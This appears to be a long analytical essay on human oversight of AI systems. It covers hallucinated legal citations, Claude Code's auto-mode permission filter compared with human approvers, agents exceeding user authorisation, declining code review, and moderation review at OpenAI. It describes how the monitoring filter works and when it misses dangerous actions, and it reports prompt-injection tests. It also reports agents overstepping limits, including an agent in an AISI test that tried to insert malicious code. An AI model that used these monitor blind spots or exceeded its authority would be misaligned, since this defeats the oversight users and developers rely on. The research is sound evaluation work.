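Court filings provide evidence from ordinary professional work. Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, courts can punish them if they don't, and looking up a case is usually quick. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that they initially stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

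Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such decisions. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is not a count of professional failures. In the US, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 cases by June 2026 (UNC Law Library, 2026, *Handling Hallucinations*). Of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, 18% fall in the category of lawyers and law firms (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), though Lee warns that such figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

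These cases prove that a duty to check and the threat of punishment do not always lead to a check. They don't show how often lawyers fail, because nobody records the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing. The number of recorded cases is roughly

*N* × *q* × (1 − *c*) × *d*,

where *N* is the number of filings that lawyers draft with AI, *q* the share of drafts with an invented citation, *c* the share of those that lawyers catch, and *d* the chance that a missed one ends up in the database. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 361 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2026, up to 10 October. If half of all missed cases reach the database, lawyers missed 722. That would fit a catch rate of 99% if 72,200 drafts contained invented citations, or a catch rate of 50% if only 1,444 did.

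A falling count is equally hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models, which would mean a lower *q*. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or courts may be commenting on fewer cases. Errors could also be shifting to types that judges are less likely to notice, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

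Software can look up every citation in a court database, which leaves lawyers more time to read the real cases and judge whether they support the argument. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records.

### Should rules rely on human oversight?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Many treat an algorithm as acceptable if a person oversees it. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He says the policies therefore legitimize flawed systems, because having a human reviewer reassures the public and reduces scrutiny without fixing the algorithm.

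The later experiments support the first part of this argument if the policies expect reviewers to catch nearly everything, but they do not show that reviewers are useless. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the physicians corrected 58% of the errors that the AI alone would have let through, but they would have done better without its advice. Whether oversight helped therefore depends on whether it is compared with the AI alone or with physicians working without AI.

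The same is true of Green's point about legitimacy. Suppose a benefits agency has an algorithm that wrongly refuses some claims, and its caseworkers overturn half of the wrong refusals. If the agency would otherwise have to abandon the algorithm, the oversight rule does harm by keeping it in use. If the agency would run it anyway, removing the caseworkers would double the number of people wrongly refused benefits. The experiments cannot show which would happen, since that depends on politics and law.

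The strongest case for keeping human oversight is that organisations can design and test it, and that without it people affected by an error may have nobody to turn to. Green's argument is compatible with testing, since he calls it vital to ensure that oversight provides the protection it promises. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Schlicker and colleagues say that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can follow a system's results across many patients.

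Reviewing a contested decision is also easier than watching for errors, because the person who appeals gives the reviewer a reason to suspect a mistake and often brings facts the system lacked. Teachers in the Greek experiment mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as things an AI grader might not know about. But people appeal only the errors they notice and have a reason to report. A student is unlikely to appeal a grade that is too high, and a patient whose heart murmur the AI missed does not know there is anything to contest.

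## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Unlike an appeal, a coding agent's approval prompt rarely gives the reviewer a reason to suspect a mistake, because most prompts concern routine steps such as running tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in "auto mode", in which an automated filter decides instead. To support the change, Anthropic tested people and the filter on the same dangerous commands. This experiment is the most direct comparison of the two.

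### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

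The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the filter blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the filter blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the filter allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
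| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to pass both the tester and the filter would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the human tester to the filter raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points and requires an approval prompt for every action.

The testers' low catch rate is the main reason, but their misses also overlapped with the filter's. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the filter missed, or about 16. They caught 6, or 5%. Chance would seldom produce so large a shortfall, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few unusual ones could account for much of the overlap.

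Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The filter's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve after many requests. It resembles the vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's observers started much higher, catching 84% of the signals. Fatigue might explain the whole decline, but it cannot explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands at the start.

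The decline may also have occurred because the long sessions included more careless testers, since someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

### Would real users do better?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and would benefit commercially from fewer interruptions. It reports that among its team and enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though the published counts are detailed enough to check the main comparison.

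The testers were also not guarding their own work. They may reasonably have assumed that nothing valuable could break, whereas a developer with a live database has more reason to read each command. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and a developer with a deadline may read less. Dangerous commands are probably also rarer in ordinary work than the one per session in the test, and the search experiments suggest that people miss more of them when they are rarer.

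These differences would have to make real users catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the filter. Even if protecting their own work tripled the catch rate, they would catch only 41%.

The experiment is less informative about the most careful users. Willison, a developer who interviewed members of the Claude Code team before the study came out, quotes one of them as saying that the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". An average of 13.6% could come from everyone reading a few prompts properly, or from a small group reading all of them. Each person received only one dangerous command, so the results cannot show which.

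### How the filter works and how often it errs

The comparison also needs a false-alarm rate for each side, but the experiment has none. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives one for an earlier version of the filter.

The filter, a language model, does not check every action. It skips file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, where version control records the changes. Users can exempt other specific actions. The filter checks the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

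The filter sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to talk the filter into approving an action. Leaving out the results also keeps the filter from reading hostile instructions planted in a web page or file, but the filter sometimes cannot tell where the agent got the name of something it proposes to delete.

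The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
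| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

With a catch rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the filter has a *d′* of about 3.9. The testers' false-alarm rate is unknown. If it was also 0.4%, their *d′* was about 1.6. If it was 3%, the share of approval prompts that real users reject, their *d′* was about 0.8. These figures are rough because the filter's two rates come from different versions and different actions. But they suggest that the filter is much better than the testers at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and doesn't just block more often.

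Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. Anthropic cites the fact that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block as evidence that the filter is useful. But if a typical session there has 26 checked actions, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions. The figure is therefore consistent with the filter stopping many dangerous actions at Gusto or almost none.

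Miss rates were lower in tests with deliberate attacks, which Anthropic arranged with outside firms. The filter missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research inserted into records of coding sessions, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with the filter off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

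### Actions the user did not mean to allow

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught at least some of them.

In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not want the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code. A person might contribute most in these cases, because the filter has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. The experiment with 1,053 testers provides little evidence on this, because its commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for.

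A filter can miss many unauthorized actions when the user's request is unclear. In an independent test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) gave 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the user was meant to have allowed, and the products' filters approved between 54% and 93% of them.

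The researchers then had the filters judge the recorded actions twice more, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating the limits.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

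For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so most of these misses were not failures of judgement. Stronger models did not consistently do better. The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, so its miss rates do not apply to ordinary coding, but they do show that an 89% catch rate on clearly dangerous commands does not hold when permissions are unclear.

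A user who knows the unstated rule could in principle stop such an action, but only by reading the approval prompt and realising that, say, job 48213 belongs to a colleague. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how often users would notice. Stating the limits at the start was more effective than any check in their study. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user may forget one.

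Sometimes no one can judge a command from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard way to remove old build files and compile a program again. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file. The approval prompt looks the same whether the command will delete only the build files or the source code and its entire history.

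To test this, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file, and 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time with no approval step and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. The researchers then replaced auto mode's filter with one that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and checks which files change. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the new filter blocked the command in only 2% of the harmless versions. The researchers ran auto mode's filter on an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% may not match Anthropic's own setup. But no model or person can tell from the command alone which version is dangerous. An approval prompt that listed the files a command would change might therefore help users too, though this study tested only automated reviewers.

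### What users approve in practice

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, while its earlier engineering account gave 93%. Anthropic takes the higher figure to suggest that many users approve by reflex, but an approval rate alone cannot show that. The experiment is better evidence because it measures the catch rate directly, though it tested hired testers rather than Claude Code users.

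The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a single command, and plans come up less often. The contrast suggests that people do read what the agent shows them when it is worth reading. But users may also reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so the contrast does not show that they would spot a dangerous step.

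Many users also arrange to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules allow any command. Far more allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff who use Codex allow every command beginning with "python". A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

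Without the filter, these users would often have no review. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so the filter checks commands that would otherwise have run without anyone looking at them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for going online or using connected tools. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for at least one type, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

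Developers who inspected "diffs", which show line-by-line changes to the code, less often approved several kinds of risky action without close review. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show that one habit causes the other. The 64% is not an error rate, because approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Users may stop reading approval prompts because they supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from before auto mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the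 agent's next stop.

Anthropic concludes that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to step in later. Experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. If they had simply stopped paying attention, one would expect them to interrupt less often.

The rise has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default, so beginners may have approved each action only because they had not yet changed the settings. People who reach 750 sessions may always have worked differently from those who gave up earlier.

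A higher interruption rate also does not mean that users stop more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a harmful command. If users interrupted 9% of turns at random, they would interrupt only 9% of the turns that contain a dangerous action, and sometimes they would be too late. A deletion can finish in less than a second, so a user who sees it only when it runs can at best prevent the next one.

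Independent data confirm that users stay involved, but not that they interrupt more over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. They objected far more often once the agent had finished. After about 46% of their requests, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Objections at that stage can get faulty code fixed, but they come too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

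The survey gives mixed support to the idea that developers have changed their strategy. It found that 57% of developers watch the agent's output and step in when needed, and 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason for stepping in. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it elsewhere. These developers more often approved actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access.

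### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under each kind of review. A model graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. It graded them for severity and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

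These figures come from real work, unlike the experiment's, but they are weaker evidence about which kind of review is safer. Suppose that people run 1,000 sessions of each kind, that 6 of each cause serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 12. If the systems also flag 89 other manual sessions and 244 other auto mode sessions, perhaps because they pick up attempts that the filter blocked, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions caused serious harm, even though the two kinds of review are equally safe. Ruling this out would require knowing what share of all sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

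Users also chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves. Anthropic had warned in its engineering account that the filter was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept the most dangerous work in manual sessions, making manual approval look worse than it is. If people instead used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, the comparison would understate how well the filter works.

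### Which actions still need a person

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its engineering account, it describes auto mode's filter as a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every action.

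The advice makes sense if people read more carefully when the stakes are high and the requests are few. The experiment provides only limited support for this, since testers caught just 17% of dangerous commands even before they had seen many approval prompts. Fewer requests would probably help, but users may also need better information, such as a list of the files a command will change or a plan they can compare with what they wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports signs of strain in reviewing single actions, and lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives.

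Asking only about irreversible actions could make the number of requests manageable. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask its user about eight of every 1,000 actions. The estimate relies on a model's classification of each action and covers many kinds of agent, so the share for coding agents may differ. The agent or filter would also have to recognise which actions are irreversible, which can be hard to tell from a command like `make clean`.

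## Developers who review the code that agents write

Developers also review an agent's finished code before it becomes part of a product. The code usually arrives as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, send back or approve. A reviewer sees the whole change and can spend hours on it, which should make errors easier to spot than in a single command, but agents produce far more code to review.

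### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

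The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The next table converts these shares into counts, setting the early 2025 total at 100 and assuming that the higher shares applied then.

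| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of unreviewed pull requests rose ninefold. A manager who counted only the comments would have thought review was keeping up.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern would fit reviewers who have a fixed amount of time for careful review. But reviewers can also read a pull request carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. AI review tools, whose coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may also have left people less to point out. The lower share of reviews with comments is therefore weak evidence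 that reviewers missed more.

Reviewers did not treat AI-authored code more leniently than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, pull requests labeled as AI-authored were as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, with no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have spent the extra time reading carefully or doing something else.

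Long waits were a problem. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of merged changes that got a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company merged changes faster overall because fewer of them went through this kind of review, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

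This was one company with generous AI budgets, but public code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% on the others. The share that got a formal human review stayed at about 80% for pull requests without such traces and was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without any explicit review.

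Many human reviewers now use AI too. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for review. Most also said they check whether AI tools' comments are valid, which takes up part of their review time.

### Are reverts a good measure of missed defects?

At the company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones, called reverts, fell slightly as human review declined. If less review had let more bad code through, reverts might have risen instead. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts are a coarse measure.

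A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The share of changes that developers revert because of defects is therefore

*d* × *n* × *r*,

where *d* is the share of merged changes with a defect, *n* the share of those defects that somebody notices, and *r* the share of noticed defects that lead to a revert. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 merged changes have a defect, people notice half of them, and they revert a fifth of those. That makes 10 reverts. If the number of defects rises to 150 but people notice only a third, there are still 10 reverts, although the number of unnoticed defects has doubled from 50 to 100.

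Both *n* and *r* could fall when agents write most of the code. Review spreads knowledge of the code as well as catching defects, so with less review, fewer people may recognise that something is wrong. And if an agent can write a repair in minutes, there is less reason to undo a whole change. Some defects also take longer to appear than the study lasted, and the share of AI-authored code was highest in the final months, when defects had the least time to appear.

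AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This result doesn't measure how often developers undo AI-authored code.

He and colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-authored code or to old bugs that developers finally had time for. To separate the two, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically with repairing their own work. The test misses defects that a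 colleague fixed, and it can't link a fix to the change that caused the problem.

Since the revert share stayed flat, there probably wasn't a wave of obvious breakages that people had to undo at once. AI review may be catching the defects that human reviewers used to catch, or human review may have been catching few serious defects in the first place. The revert share would be flat in either case, so it can't show which is true.

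### How developers supervise agents

Company records show who approved a change but not how closely they read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

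Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote any code. Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They also worked out a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to be completely hands-off, because the agent had made a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

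The participants rarely watched agents work. When they did, they mostly glanced at the log or noticed when a run was taking unusually long. Two said that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one of them usually stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. In the survey in the previous section, by contrast, most developers said they watch the agent's output. The researchers suggest that their participants gave agents small, quick tasks, which left little to watch.

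Reviewing the finished code was the most discussed form of supervision, and developers found it hard because they had not written the code. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers also had to review the code again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others.

To save time, many developers relied on signs that the code was probably right. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on tests, and one argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Many skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

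Developers also trusted agents more in areas they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. That would appear in company records as a complete human review, but someone new to a language may not recognise its typical errors.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair when a mistake would do little harm. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that person to know how it worked. But the interviews can't show how many defects each approach missed, and developers may review less carefully when they are busy than they say they do.

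### Checking afterwards, watching live and steering

A wrong method can still produce a right answer, so tests can miss the error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe such a case from a computational biology laboratory. They observed biologists and computer scientists, rather than professional software developers, testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

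In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used data from a single fly instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

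This kind of after-the-fact review, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, can examine everything an agent did, but it comes late and the records can be very long. In a study they cite, a team of five agents answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, far more than most people would read to check one answer.

Live monitoring can prevent damage, but the person has to interpret the same large amount of information while it is still changing. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few signals that would reveal an important failure instead of everything the agent does. For example, a scientist in the laboratory used a simple graph of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on the graph don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong.

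Such a signal catches only some errors. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the graph still looks plausible. The example is also indirect evidence about live monitoring, because the team examined results and logs after each run rather than watching its agents continuously.

Steering means setting the agent's limits and instructions before it starts, and it includes both the advance limits and the joint planning that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. It can prevent errors, but only those that somebody foresaw. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. The agent filled any gaps with its own assumptions, but if the prompt contained too much, the scientists had done the hardest part themselves and could no longer tell whether the agent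 was competent. The permission tests in the previous section support steering more directly, since agents stopped exceeding the limits of their authority once the request stated those limits.

Passi and Singh conclude that it is unfair to make users responsible for overseeing agents that were not designed for oversight. They want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to decide in advance who may stop an agent, and to give that person enough time, training and access to the agent's records. These recommendations are sensible given the cases, but the fieldwork did not test whether they help people find more errors.

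### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Training could make this worse if developers of agents treat user approval as a sign of success, since they may then train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

The interviews and the approval experiment in the previous section are direct evidence for the argument's first claim, that current agents are hard to supervise. Most of the evidence for its second claim, that people lose the ability to supervise agents by doing it for a long time, comes from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older forms of automation (including Bainbridge's argument that operators lose their skills), an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies,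 and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents comes largely from developers' own accounts. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show that developers understand code less well when an agent wrote it. Even the most skilled reviewer would be less familiar with such code, so this doesn't necessarily mean that developers have lost skill. The three qualitative works also share an author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A direct test would measure how many known defects developers find before and after several months of heavy agent use, and compare them with developers who kept writing code by hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop through training as a possibility but have not measured it.

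They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The objection still has some force, because the developers interviewed had already learned to set limits, plan first and hand over small tasks, but nobody has measured whether these habits improve their oversight.

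Mitchell and colleagues propose more than a dozen changes, and evidence from other fields suggests that some are more promising. Planting known errors in an agent's work would let an organisation measure what its reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons. Having people record their own view before they see the AI's is less certain to help, because it did not make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound experiment. Enforced breaks made no difference to professional X-ray screeners in an hour-long test.

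Another proposal is for an agent to finish a logical unit of work and present it as one set of changes, so that the reviewer doesn't have to approve each step separately. Developers could also regularly do some of their work without AI to keep their skills. Organisations could track whether people spend less time on reviews as the changes grow larger, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people might game the measure.

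The proposal most relevant to the company that doubled its output is to remove targets that discourage careful review. The company's official measure of success was the number of merged pull requests, so reviewers improved the figure by approving doubtful changes, even faulty ones, instead of holding them up.

### Catches are visible, misses are not

Human review of code sometimes stops a serious problem. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, an AI agent tried without authorisation to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

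The case shows that a person can catch such an attempt, but one success can't show how often reviewers do. Maintainers of open-source projects also regularly receive code from strangers and have reason to be suspicious of it. An employee approving the fiftieth change of the week from a trusted colleague's agent may read less closely.

Field studies show what short experiments cannot, such as how a company reorganises its reviews over many months when the workload doubles, or which checks people drop first. They also involve real deadlines and consequences. But they cannot measure what share of defects reviewers catch, because nobody has a complete list of the defects in real code.

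An organisation can estimate how many defects its code review misses by having two people separately review the same random sample of merged changes. Suppose the first finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first catches 60% of defects and that the sample contains about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 escaped both. This works only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If some defects are too subtle for either of them, the true total is higher than the estimate and the true catch rate is lower.

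## How AI companies' staff review flagged conversations

AI companies also employ people to read chatbot conversations that a filter has flagged. The problems these reviewers miss are even harder to count than missed defects in code, because the harm may happen months later and where the company cannot see it.

### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.

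The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case to someone who will examine it more closely. OpenAI closes the account for a serious violation. It may also ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases in depth. They assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

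OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A novelist and someone planning an attack may both ask how a gunman would get into a school, and the rest of the conversation may be the only way to tell them apart. But software can read the rest of the conversation too, and OpenAI already has a model write short-lived safety summaries so that ChatGPT can take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. The main things human reviewers add are therefore interpretation and accountability for the decision to send police to a user's home.

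Reviewers also lack much of the information they need to judge whether a threat is credible. They cannot interview the user, call the family or find out whether there is a gun in the house. The police can do all of these things, but only if someone reports the threat to them.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

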